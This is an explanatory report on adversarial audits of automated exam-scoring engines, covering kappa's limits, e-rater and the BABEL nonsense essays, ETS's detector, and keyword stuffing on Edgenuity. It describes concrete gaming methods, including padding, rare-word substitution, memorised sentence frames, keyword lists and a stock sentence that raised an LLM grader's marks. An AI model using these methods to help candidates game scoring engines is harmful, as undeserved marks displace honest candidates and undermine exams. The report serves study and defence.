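# Adversarial auditing of AI that scores high-stakes exams

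## How machines score exam answers and what an adversarial audit tests

In automated scoring, software marks exam answers. This is difficult for constructed responses, which are answers of anything from a sentence to a full essay that candidates compose themselves instead of picking from a list. A scoring engine is software that marks these responses using fixed rules, a trained statistical model or a large language model. Engines have long marked essays in the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for graduate schools, and in the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* that engines had scored the answers of about fifteen million people in three years. In an adversarial audit, people or programs try to make an engine give undeserved marks or mark good answers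 down, and they record the results.

An exam is high-stakes when its result decides something the candidate badly wants and cannot easily get another way. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) lists employment, education and national residency status as the stakes in English tests. School-leaving exams are similar, because pupils sit a standard test on the understanding that universities and employers will accept the result. High stakes give candidates a reason to look for weak points in a scoring engine, and give tutors and websites a reason to sell what they find, whereas the same engine could score classroom quizzes for years without anyone attacking it.

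### Four kinds of engine

Scoring engines differ mainly in where human judgement enters. Williamson compares the main types in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026 by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. The table follows that comparison but combines two types of neural network in one row.

| Engine | What goes in | What comes out | Same answer, same mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
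| Keyword rules | The answer, and a list of accepted words or patterns | The marks attached to each match | Always |
| Model trained on measured text features | Measurements of the answer, such as length or range of vocabulary | A weighted combination of the measurements, converted to a mark | Always |
| Neural network trained on human-marked answers | The text itself, turned into numbers | A prediction of the mark a human would give | Always if developers train it from scratch; not necessarily if they start from an existing language model |
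| Prompted large language model | An instruction containing the mark scheme and the answer | Text containing a mark, or a set of judgements that other software adds up | Not necessarily |

If the answer to a question is "oxygen", a keyword rule gives one mark to everyone who wrote the word and nothing to everyone else. Examiners exercise all their judgement when they write the rule, deciding which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts. This works for single words but gets worse as answers get longer. Zhao and Li (2026) point out in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* that a pupil can use the expected words but state the relation between them backwards, or get the science right in quite different words.

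A feature-based engine starts from measurements that its developers choose, sometimes more than a thousand of them. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best reproduce the marks humans gave to a set of training answers. An expert can read those weights, which is an advantage, but the procedure gives more weight to qualities that the software measures well. Williamson describes how it can give a lot of influence to a minor quality of writing that the engine measures precisely, and little to an important one that it measures badly. Developers are often tempted to include length because it may bring machine marks closer to human marks, even though nobody set out to test how much candidates can write.

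With a neural network, developers no longer choose the features, because the network learns its own from human-marked answers. Developers can train a network from scratch or fine-tune an existing language model, such as Google's BERT, by continuing its training on marked answers. In both cases, not even an expert can trace why one essay got a 4 and another a 3. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, reports that fine-tuned models still tend to outperform prompted language models when there are enough marked answers to train on.

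A prompted large language model can score answers without any marked examples, which is much of its appeal for exams that set new questions every year. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried this on 1,752 handwritten papers from a Belgian entrance exam in mathematics for engineering students. For each question, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received an image of the candidate's work and a list of criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. It returned true or false for each criterion, with reasons, and ordinary code added up the points. The totals correlated with human marks at between 0.92 and 0.97. Two runs over the same papers differed by an average of 0.58 points on a 40-point scale.

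That variation is small, and other set-ups vary more. Setting a language model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not guarantee identical output, though many users assume it does. Whether the marks repeat depends on the exam and the model. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that five reruns at temperature zero reproduced every mark on one computer-science exam but only 59.3% of the marks on another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a small test on Thai bar exam essays, Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically the same marks in three consecutive runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not.

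Summary statistics can hide differences between repeat runs. Zhao and Li had three models score 996 short science answers three times each. The reliability coefficients for the averaged scores were all above 0.97, but the rate at which repeat runs gave exactly the same score ranged from 36% to 72%. That rate matters to a candidate one mark below a pass. Consistent scores can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked 60 essays in much the same order on every run, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, but its ranking had almost no relation to the human one, with a correlation of about 0.1.

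If a scoring engine always gives the same answer the same mark, a trick that works once on that answer will work every time, and a tutor can sell it with confidence. The trick may not work every time if marks vary, and an auditor then has to submit each test answer several times to find out what mark it tends to get.

### Where the engine sits

When someone tricks a scoring engine into giving a wrong mark, the harm depends on what happens to that mark afterwards. Suppose a candidate hands in an answer worth 1 out of 5 and the engine gives it 5.

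If the engine is the sole marker, no human judges the answer and the candidate gets 5. (Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker in England.) Under hybrid scoring, the engine marks most answers, while humans mark a sample and any answer automatically flagged as unusual. The candidate still gets 5 unless the answer is flagged or falls in the sample, and a 10% sample misses nine in ten such answers. The safety of a hybrid system therefore depends heavily on its flags, and a well-made trick may not trigger them because it looks ordinary.

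An engine can also be the second marker alongside a human who marks every answer. Some programmes average the two marks, which would give our candidate 3. Others send the answer to another human when the two marks are far apart, which would probably give 1. Uto notes that exam bodies often use engines for this kind of double marking, or to check human marks, rather than to replace humans altogether.

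In AI moderation, the human marks stand, and the engine flags markers whose marks differ too much from its own. In this example, the candidate gets the human mark of 1, and the four-mark gap only sends a supervisor to check a marker who did nothing wrong.

Human involvement protects less than it seems to if the humans see the machine's mark first. Williamson warns that reviewers may drift towards that mark or approve it without proper scrutiny, and cites evidence that people may check work less well than they would do it themselves, particularly when most of it is correct. Some test providers instead design the test to limit the engine's effect on the total score. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes how the Duolingo English Test confines any score from a language model to one component of writing, so that manipulating the model can change the total only through that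 component.

### Quadratic weighted kappa, and what it misses

The usual evidence that an engine works is a set of agreement statistics, which measure how closely its marks match human marks on ordinary answers. The standard one for essays is quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here *i* is the human's mark, *j* is the engine's mark and *N* is the number of possible marks. *O* counts the answers that received each pair of marks, and *E* is the count expected if the same marks were paired at random. The weight *w* penalizes each mismatch in proportion to the square of the gap, so a miss of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a miss of one. The factor (*N* − 1)² cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so kappa equals one minus the average squared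 disagreement divided by the average squared disagreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the marks agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as well as random pairing would predict.

Squaring sounds like a good defence against gaming, because gamed answers produce big gaps. The following invented numbers show why it isn't.

Suppose an engine marks 10,000 scripts from 0 to 5, and the squared differences between its marks and human marks average 0.30. If both sets of marks have the same average and a standard deviation of one mark, the squared differences would average 2.0 by chance. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.30/2.0 = 0.85.

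If 20 more candidates have learned a trick that gets each of them four marks more than a human would give, each adds 16 to the sum of squared differences, which rises from 3,000 to 3,320. The average squared difference over 10,020 scripts is then 0.331, and with the chance figure held at 2.0, kappa is about 0.83. Each of the 20 has gained most of the mark range unearned, but kappa has fallen by less than 0.02. It still counts as "almost perfect" agreement, which *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) gives as the conventional reading of any value from 0.80 up.

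An analyst who noticed the drop in kappa could not tell what caused it, because kappa would fall by the same amount if the engine and the human now differed by one mark on 320 honest scripts where they used to agree. Measuring the drop also requires humans to mark all 10,020 scripts, which the engine is meant to make unnecessary. If humans marked only a random sample of 500, it would contain one gamed script on average, and none about 36% of the time.

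The problem is worse before launch, because the trial answers come from people with no reason to cheat. The trial then contains no gamed scripts, and kappa is 0.85. Williamson cites a warning from earlier testing research that candidates are very likely to change how they write once they know a machine will mark them, so figures from a trial under other conditions may be misleading.

Kabra and colleagues showed directly that scoring models can agree with human raters on ordinary essays without being robust to altered ones. They took five essay-scoring models, several of them published on the basis of their kappa, and altered essays by up to a quarter, for instance by inserting song lyrics or unrelated lines from Wikipedia. Human raters took off three to four points on a ten-point scale, while the models took off two at most and added about one for some alterations. Those models predate today's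 language models, so the results are weak evidence about current engines, but kappa still doesn't measure robustness.

Correlation, another common agreement statistic, has a further limitation, because it does not reflect how harsh or lenient a scorer is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Their correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient model were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale.

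### What an adversarial audit looks for

Whether a mark is undeserved depends on the construct, the skill or knowledge a test is meant to measure. Spelling is part of the construct in a writing test but not in a test of teamwork. Gaming means winning marks through features of an answer that do not show the skill being tested. Samant and colleagues use other researchers' definition of gaming as "construct-irrelevant response strategies that misrepresent or obscure a test taker's true ability". They list repeated text, gibberish and inserted topic words among the common techniques. An off-topic answer is a borderline case, since the candidate may have misread the question or typed in the wrong box.

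The most obvious thing to test is whether answers can get high marks they don't deserve. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026), who work for the Canadian testing company Acuity Insights, tested their own engine, which uses language models to mark short answers about handling situations at work or in class. They altered 545 real answers and scored them again. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average mark from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas some older engines had rewarded repetition. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but did not affect the average. Adding one stock sentence about approaching the situation respectfully and without judgement raised it to 3.28.

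That effect is very small on average, as Walsh and Ivan say, but the spread of marks also narrowed. This would fit with weak answers gaining more than strong ones, and weak candidates are the ones who would memorise such a sentence. Walsh and Ivan tried only one sentence and say that combinations need more study, whereas a determined candidate would try hundreds of sentences and keep the best.

Audits can also check whether good but unusual answers get undeserved low marks. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gives the example of young children who spell by sound. A teacher can often work out what they mean, but a language model may not match their spellings to any word. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a university exam in which the AI gave only part marks to an entirely correct answer because it had matched the student's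 values to the wrong hydrogen atoms.

A candidate whose mark is unfairly low can complain and ask for a rescore (a second marking, usually by a human), but nobody asks for one because a mark was too high. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) treats this difference as a reason to worry mainly about low marks, and calls an over-credited answer lenient at worst. That may be fair for a university course in which everyone can pass, but it is wrong wherever candidates compete for places, because undeserved marks push other candidates down the list. Complaints will not reveal these marks, so auditors have to look for them.

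An audit can also target operating faults, which can affect more people at once. The scoring method may be sound, but a file goes missing, a setting is wrong, or a supplier replaces the model. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* found nine records in which one human grader's mark was zero only because the system had stored an empty slot as a zero. Williamson mentions a language model that can return a punctuation mark instead of a score. In Sunkavalli's study, all five changes of model version shifted the marks, by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and one supplier withdrew a model halfway through the study. An auditor can test for such faults by planting blank pages, corrupted files and answers with known marks, then checking the output.

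An adversarial audit overlaps with two better-established exercises, the validity study and the bias audit. A validity study gathers evidence on whether marks mean what their users take them to mean. It covers the questions, the mark scheme, agreement with human markers and the consequences of using the results. Good guidance on such studies asks for tests with atypical answers, but most of the evidence comes from typical candidates doing their honest best. A bias audit compares how an engine scores different groups. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* gives one example of what such an audit might find. ChatGPT gave the same piece of work 1 out of 2 when it was labelled as a white student's and 0 when it was labelled as a Black student's. A proper bias audit would need many such examples.

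An adversarial audit is meant to find the worst that a motivated person could do, so a representative set of answers is of little use. It produces a list of tricks, with the marks each one gains and how hard it is to learn. Finding no tricks is only weak evidence that the engine is robust, because the testers may have had too little time or not known how it worked. The record therefore has to show who tried, for how long and with what knowledge of the engine.

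## E-rater and the nonsense essays

E-rater is the essay-scoring engine of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). ETS has used it since 1999, and people have been trying to trick it for almost as long. Both ETS and its critics published what they tried, so there is an unusually long record of attacks on this one engine.

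### What e-rater measures

E-rater is a feature-based engine that combines its measurements of an essay, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, in a linear formula:

$$\text{mark} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version in which developers could fit the weights *b* to human marks, as usual, or let experts set them by judgement. ETS can use one set of weights for every question in a test because most of the features concern form, not content. ETS's research compendium, *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (edited by Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), reports eleven features. Only two measure content, by comparing the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question.

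The table covers the main features listed in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), by Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, three researchers who worked on the engine. The last column adds an obvious way to raise each measurement without writing a better essay.

| Feature | What the software measures | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage and mechanics | Errors it can detect, such as misspellings | Memorise correct sentences |
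| Organisation | Number of sections it finds | Add paragraphs |
| Development | Average length of those sections | Pad each paragraph |
| Vocabulary sophistication | How rare the words are | Learn a list of rare words |
| Lexical complexity | How long the words are | Prefer long words |
| Sentence variety | Range of sentence structures | Memorise a few complex patterns |

E-rater measures organisation by the number of sections in an essay and development by their average length. Multiplying the two gives the length of the essay, so together they reward writing more. The formula adds the features, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. A nonsense essay loses marks only if some feature measures whether the essay makes sense.

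### ETS asks people to trick its engine

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) reported an early adversarial audit they ran for ETS in *Stumping E-Rater*. They recruited 27 writers, including undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. ETS told the writers how e-rater worked in general, which techniques it used and which cue words it looked for. The researchers asked each writer to write two essays on each of two GRE questions, one that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate, and to explain why they expected each result.

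Two trained readers marked the 63 submitted essays without knowing what each writer intended. According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman, 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high did so, but only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low did. Some of the gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers' were just half a mark on a six-point scale, which means little when the two readers gave different marks to 48% of the essays. Counting only gaps of a full mark or more, 20 of the 30 essays scored too high and 6 of the 24 scored too low, as intended. Eight essays gained two marks or more. The study had no ordinary essays by the same writers for comparison, so part of the upward gap could be general leniency in e-rater.

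Writers gained most by repeating the same paragraphs several times, or by repeating one paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few new key words and the other sentences reordered. Others rambled or argued badly while using relevant words and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds that some essays that got e-rater's top mark merely agreed with an argument they were supposed to analyse. The essays that e-rater underrated used subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

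E-rater agreed with human readers much more often on ordinary essays than on essays written to trick it. In a separate ETS study of GRE essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, e-rater came within one mark of human readers 93% of the time. On the trick essays, it did so only 65% of the time, while the two human readers came within one mark of each other 92% of the time.

Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might score inaccurately if used alone in a high-stakes test. ETS then added one flag that sent essays with repeated text to human markers, and another for essays that shared few words with the question. It began using e-rater in GRE scoring in 2008. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some flags of this kind were more consistent than others at identifying essays that e-rater and humans would score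 differently.

### BABEL

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been fooling scoring engines by hand for years. Defenders of the engines replied that expert writers could fool them but students could not. Perelman then decided to try fooling them with a computer, which was less intelligent than any student. He later helped persuade Australia's education ministers to postpone machine marking.

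In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language generator, or BABEL, in four weeks of weekly meetings. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they designed it largely around ETS's published account of e-rater's features. The user types one to three keywords, and the program builds random sentences from a grammar, filling them with the keywords and long, rare words. One essay about theatre begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life."

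The essays got high marks from all four engines the team could reach: e-rater, LightSide, MIT's EASE, and MY Access!, a classroom version of the commercial engine IntelliMetric. The education blog Curmudgucation (2014) reports that MY Access! gave an essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6, with strong marks for "focus and meaning". According to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*, MY Access! used the same scoring technology as the Graduate Management Admission Test for business schools. The team did not test Pearson's engine because the company had refused in 2012 to let Perelman try it.

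The best data concern e-rater. Perelman paid to use an ETS practice website that marked essays on GRE questions with e-rater alone, and got marks for 38 BABEL essays. Sixteen got 6 out of 6, eighteen got 5 and four got 4. Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator* gives each essay's length, and the marks show a clear pattern when the essays are grouped by length.

| Words | Essays | Mark of 4 | Mark of 5 | Mark of 6 | Average |
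|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 600–949 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 950–999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 5.7 |

Perelman made the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. They were no more meaningful than the short ones, yet they scored about a mark and a half higher. (One essay of 1,071 words scored 0 because it exceeded the engine's length limit.) The groups are small, but it is hard to see what besides length could explain the difference.

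E-rater also missed errors in the essays, such as "a affirmation". Perelman cites research in which ETS's classroom version of the engine caught only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors.

ETS has since changed its terms of access. Perelman says the company will let him test e-rater only if it can first review his publications and remove references to itself or its products. Those terms would make it very hard for an outside auditor to work.

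### The human marker and the detector

ETS's simplest reply is that BABEL would fail in a live test because a human also marks the essay. Cahill and colleagues say that in tests such as the GRE and TOEFL, if the human's mark and e-rater's differ widely, the essay goes to expert human markers and ETS typically discards e-rater's mark.

How well this protects the test depends on the rule for combining marks. In 2014, ETS used e-rater on the GRE only as a check. If its rounded mark differed from the human's, a second human read the essay, and the reported mark always came from humans. ETS chose this rule partly because e-rater marked essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than humans did, and averaging would have carried that difference into the results. By March 2020, however, ETS was averaging the human and e-rater marks when they closely agreed, according to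 its website as quoted by Perelman.

Averaging the human and e-rater marks prevents extreme gaming but still rewards modest gaming. Suppose a human gives an essay the 3 it deserves, but padding raises e-rater's mark to 4. Under the 2014 rule, a second human reads the essay and the result stays at about 3. Under averaging, the candidate gets 3.5 if marks one point apart count as close agreement. A BABEL essay gains nothing under either rule, because a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from the human would send it to another human reader.

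ETS also built a detector. For 100 questions from five writing tasks, Cahill and colleagues generated about 109,000 BABEL essays. (Their text gives 106,239, but their table adds up to 109,211.) Two of the tasks came from a graduate admissions test, one from a test for trainee teachers and two from a test of English. Perelman says these tests are almost certainly the GRE, Praxis and TOEFL. A 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the nonsense essays 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, gave many more 3s on three of the tasks. On one of the English tasks, in which candidates compare two sources, the marks did not change, and nearly all were 5s.

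The researchers then compared the nonsense essays with about 97,000 essays by real candidates, chosen to have similar e-rater marks. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of measurements have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. For rarity of vocabulary it was 1 on every task, because no real candidate in the sample used words as rare as BABEL's. Rare vocabulary was therefore the clearest sign that an essay was fake, even though e-rater scored it as a feature of good writing.

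The detector is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, and it uses e-rater's own features. After training on 80% of the essays, it sorted the remaining 41,260 without error. The researchers then ran it on 434,656 essays from live tests to see how often it would flag honest candidates. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. Human markers had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable or worth 0, and had given 31 others a 1 and the last a 2. The figure of 76 flagged essays in the paper's abstract covers one task only. A false alarm also does little harm, since a flagged essay goes to a human.

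These figures are excellent, but for a narrow task, because the training and test essays came from the same generator. Perfect accuracy shows that the detector recognises BABEL, but not what happens if someone changes the word list or puts three nonsense paragraphs among three sensible ones. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that partial nonsense would be harder to identify. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) in Colorado accused ETS of catching the people who exposed the failure instead of doing its own job better. That is a little unfair, since the 2016 engine did mark the nonsense lower on some tasks, but the detector itself did not change the scoring formula.

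The same paper describes a more general approach, which represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar lists, and averaged the similarity over every pair of content words in an essay. Real essays had more closely related words than BABEL essays on all five tasks. On four tasks the two groups overlapped little, with Kolmogorov–Smirnov values of 0.90 to 0.98. On the source-comparison task, where e-rater had given nonsense its highest scores, the value was 0.60. A later patent by Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023), with the same title as their paper, covers the classifier.

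### Does an essay that nobody could write prove anything?

Cahill and colleagues argue that no student is likely to write text as incoherent as BABEL's in an exam. Perelman agrees that candidates could not use the generator during an exam and calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem". BABEL was a research tool meant to show what e-rater rewards.

The BABEL essays contain no argument, so the scores of 4 to 6 out of 6 that E-rater gave them came only from the features it measures. These scores don't show how many marks a real candidate could gain by learning some of BABEL's habits, and the evidence on that is mixed.

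In an experiment that Cahill and colleagues summarise, ETS replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater mark. Perelman rightly objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay, but the result suggests that using a few impressive words has little effect on the mark.

Length is easier to fake, but GRE candidates have only 30 minutes for each essay. Writing 950 words in that time would mean typing about 32 words a minute without a pause. Few people could compose at that speed, though a fast typist could reproduce memorised text. A BABEL essay of around 500 words requires only 17 words a minute, and four of the five essays under 600 words got a 4.

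The sentences are also easier to memorise than they look. The theatre essay and another on education both open with the claim that their topic will always be part of human life, and soon place something in a realm of philosophy. A candidate could memorise a page of such frames and insert the topic. Some candidates may already do something similar. One of the real essays that ETS's detector flagged was about flatworms that lacked "characteristic predators" and called the reading passage the "perusing" section, as if someone had replaced the words of an ordinary essay with synonyms. Human markers gave nearly all such flagged essays very low marks or none.

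The gap for mainland China might be further evidence. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman suggested that coaching schools there taught students to memorise large chunks of text, which human raters marked down as somewhat off topic but e-rater rewarded. Later ETS work pointed to other causes, including e-rater's leniency towards grammatical errors and its tendency to overvalue long essays, so the gap does not measure gaming alone.

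The 2001 study is better evidence because its writers had no generator, yet when they tried to raise a score, they succeeded by a mark or more two-thirds of the time. They had a description of the engine, and many were experts, but test-preparation companies can supply both. The objection to BABEL is therefore a sound defence of a test in which a human reads every essay, but a much weaker defence of an engine that marks alone.

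### The GRE and TOEFL in 2026

E-rater still marks GRE essays. In November 2026, ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* said that each essay receives an e-rater score and that ETS also checks all essays with similarity-detection software. It did not say how ETS combines that score with a human one. *GRE Analytical Writing Scores*, by the test-preparation company Manhattan Review, says that at least one trained human reads each essay.

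The TOEFL seems to have gone further. ETS (2013) wrote that "human labor cannot simply be replaced with machines". Its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* says that ETS's AI scoring engine will score writing and speaking in the revised 2026 test, and calls human rating critical because the engine learns from it. TOEFL Resources, a tutor's blog, quotes another ETS document saying that AI "manages most of the scoring" while humans review a sample. Traditionally, the blog notes, a human and a machine both marked every response. *2026 TOEFL iBT*, a notice from Sabancı University in Turkey, says that humans and machines both still evaluate the responses but that the proportions are unclear.

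If the blog's reading is right, the TOEFL now uses hybrid scoring, and ETS can no longer argue that a human would have seen the nonsense. ETS does not say whether the new engine is e-rater or a successor, so it may not give BABEL essays the high marks they got in 2016, and finding out would require running the test again.

ETS's own research director, Hao (2026), reports in *AI-assisted Writing* that e-rater also marked GRE essays written by language models higher than trained humans did. The essays had excellent grammar and organisation but often thin reasoning, and e-rater gave grammar and organisation their usual weight. Hao argues that this is not a flaw in e-rater, because its developers trained it on human writing, in which good language and good reasoning tend to go together. Hao also considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised writing, but a candidate can memorise an AI-written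 essay before a supervised exam. Unlike a BABEL essay, it would look normal to a human marker.

### Length and language models

Replacing e-rater's formula with a language model would remove the explicit reward for length, though the model might still favour long essays. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (April 2026), Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska compared human marks with those of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They calculated how strongly each set of marks correlated with word count in three collections of essays.

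| Essays | Human marks and length | Model marks and length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: US school essays, one overall mark | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS: learners of English, three marks each | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE: learners of English, six marks each | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The figures don't quite support Kucia and colleagues' conclusions that the model does not rely too heavily on length and that, on the US school essays, it avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality. Marks that were just a noisy copy of the human marks would also correlate less strongly with length. The agreement figures in the paper imply that the model's marks on the school essays correlated with human marks at about 0.6. If length affected the model's marks only through whatever the humans were rewarding, the expected correlation with length would be about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43, close to the 0.47 observed.

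On ELLIPSE, where the correlation between model and human scores was about 0.5, the same calculation predicts 0.09. The observed figure was 0.33, so the model's scores did seem to follow length, or something correlated with it, more than human scores did. Llama-3.1-70B is also well behind current models, and the study left out commercial models.

None of these correlations shows whether padding raises a score, because longer essays are often better. To find out, an auditor would have to add empty words to an essay and score it again, as Walsh and Ivan did with their own engine.

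## Keyword stuffing on Edgenuity and in short-answer scoring

Short answers leave less room for padding than essays, and markers judge them more on content than style. Some engines still score them with keyword rules. In September 2020 a family in Los Angeles showed how easily pupils could beat such a rule on Edgenuity, an online platform that provides courses, tests and automatic marking to American secondary schools.

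Lazare Simmons, aged 12, had just started junior high school, and all lessons were online because of the pandemic. His first history homework got 50 out of 100. His mother, Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, told him that some teachers mark more harshly than others. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, Lazare answered that the mark had come back less than a second after he submitted his work, which was too fast for a teacher to have read it.

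Dana Simmons watched her son Lazare work over the next few days. Edgenuity showed the correct answers at the end of each assignment, and from these she guessed that the software checked for particular words. Lazare then began writing two full sentences followed by a list of every word that might be relevant, mostly from the article or video the question was about. Simmons tweeted that the result was "100% on every assignment," as quoted in The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*.

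Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) reprints one of the answers, to a question about how Constantinople's location helped it grow rich. The answer ends with "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa". The two sentences before that list place the city between two seas and between Europe and Asia Minor, on many trade routes, and a teacher might have given them good marks. This answer therefore doesn't show how much the list added to the score.

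Other pupils' accounts are better evidence that pupils got marks without answering the question. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes interviews by the technology site The Verge, in which two pupils at other schools said they often pasted the question into the answer box. One had done so for a whole semester and got full credit "pretty much every time". Another pupil had submitted batches of related words only when "completely clueless", and said it worked more often than not. These are a few pupils' recollections, but they fit the rule that Edgenuity had published.

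### Why the rule had to fail

Edgenuity's help pages described two versions of the rule. On some questions, an answer with no keywords earned 0% and an answer with at least one earned 100%. On others, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer contained.

Suppose the keywords for the Constantinople question are *trade*, *wealth*, *ships*, *India* and *China*, each worth 20% under the second version. These keywords and the answers below are invented.

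| Answer | Keywords | One is enough | 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants sailing between the two seas had to stop there and pay tolls. | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Its place on the trade routes brought it wealth. | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| It was too far inland for ships, so it had no trade. | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| Trade wealth ships India China Spain silk gold | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The best answer gets nothing, and a false one gets the same mark as a true one. The list wins under both versions because neither takes marks off for a wrong word, so adding words can raise the mark but never lower it. A pupil doesn't need to know the keywords either. If each guessed word has a chance *p* of being a keyword, independently of the others, then a list of *m* words contains at least one with probability

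$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If each word has a one-in-five chance of matching a keyword, a list of ten words will include at least one match 89% of the time, and a list of twenty will 99% of the time. Pasting in the question works for a similar reason, since a question usually names the topic.

Small fixes would not help much. Deducting marks for extra words would penalise honest pupils who write more than they need to. A grammar check would catch a bare list of keywords, but a pupil could put the same words into sentences. Neither fix would distinguish the second answer in the table from the third.

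### Coursework in 20,000 schools

Edgenuity was marking graded coursework, not a public examination. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* says it was reportedly used in more than 20,000 schools, including schools in 20 of the country's 25 largest districts, but that short answers were only a small part of the work.

Edgenuity made keyword stuffing unusually easy to discover. Pupils got a mark immediately, saw the correct answers, and could try again on the next assignment, all with internet access. Candidates in an exam hall have none of these advantages, but a tutor could look for the trick on practice tests. Using it takes no preparation, because candidates can copy words straight from the question.

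One pupil said they would not have passed a second-year algebra course without the exploit (Low, 2020, a blogger's repost of The Verge's article). The pupil could find keyword lists or sample answers online "nine times out of ten" but worked only three of the terms into each answer, explaining, "Any good cheater doesn't aim for a perfect score". An auditor who tested only obvious word lists would miss this kind of gaming, and so would a flag designed to catch such lists.

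In a statement quoted by Curmudgucation, Edgenuity said in its defence that its algorithms were there "only to provide scoring guidance to teachers". Teachers could change any mark, but when no teacher opened an answer, the algorithm alone marked it. Fox Business reports that teachers seldom changed marks, and one pupil told The Verge that if teachers were looking at the answers, they didn't care.

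Dana Simmons was also worried about who benefits. She told The Verge that her son was getting an A+ because his parents had graduate degrees and an interest in technology, and that otherwise he would still be getting Fs. The same inequality is likely in public exams, where some families can pay for coaching and others can't.

### Did Edgenuity change the rule?

It is unclear whether the company ever dropped the keyword rule. Edgenuity is now part of Imagine Learning, which advertises a plagiarism checker, a warning when pupils move through activities too quickly, and a detector for AI-written text (Imagine Learning, 2024). None of these is designed to catch a pupil's own list of relevant words. Imagine Learning's *Grading Assistant in Imagine EdgeEX* (2024) describes AI that suggests comments on short pieces of writing, which teachers can change, but this tool belongs to a newer line of courses.

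Edgenuity still grades some work automatically. Imagine Learning's *Mid-Year Dashboard Management* (2024) tells teachers to look for yellow alerts, which mark assignments that need manual grading, and to grade them using a sample answer, a suggested score or a rubric. In April 2026 the company reported a fault that made scoring alerts appear for automatically graded activities, according to IsDown's *Imagine Edgenuity Scoring Alerts Appearing for Auto-Graded Activities* (2026). If such an alert is a fault, teachers normally get no prompt to look at automatically graded work.

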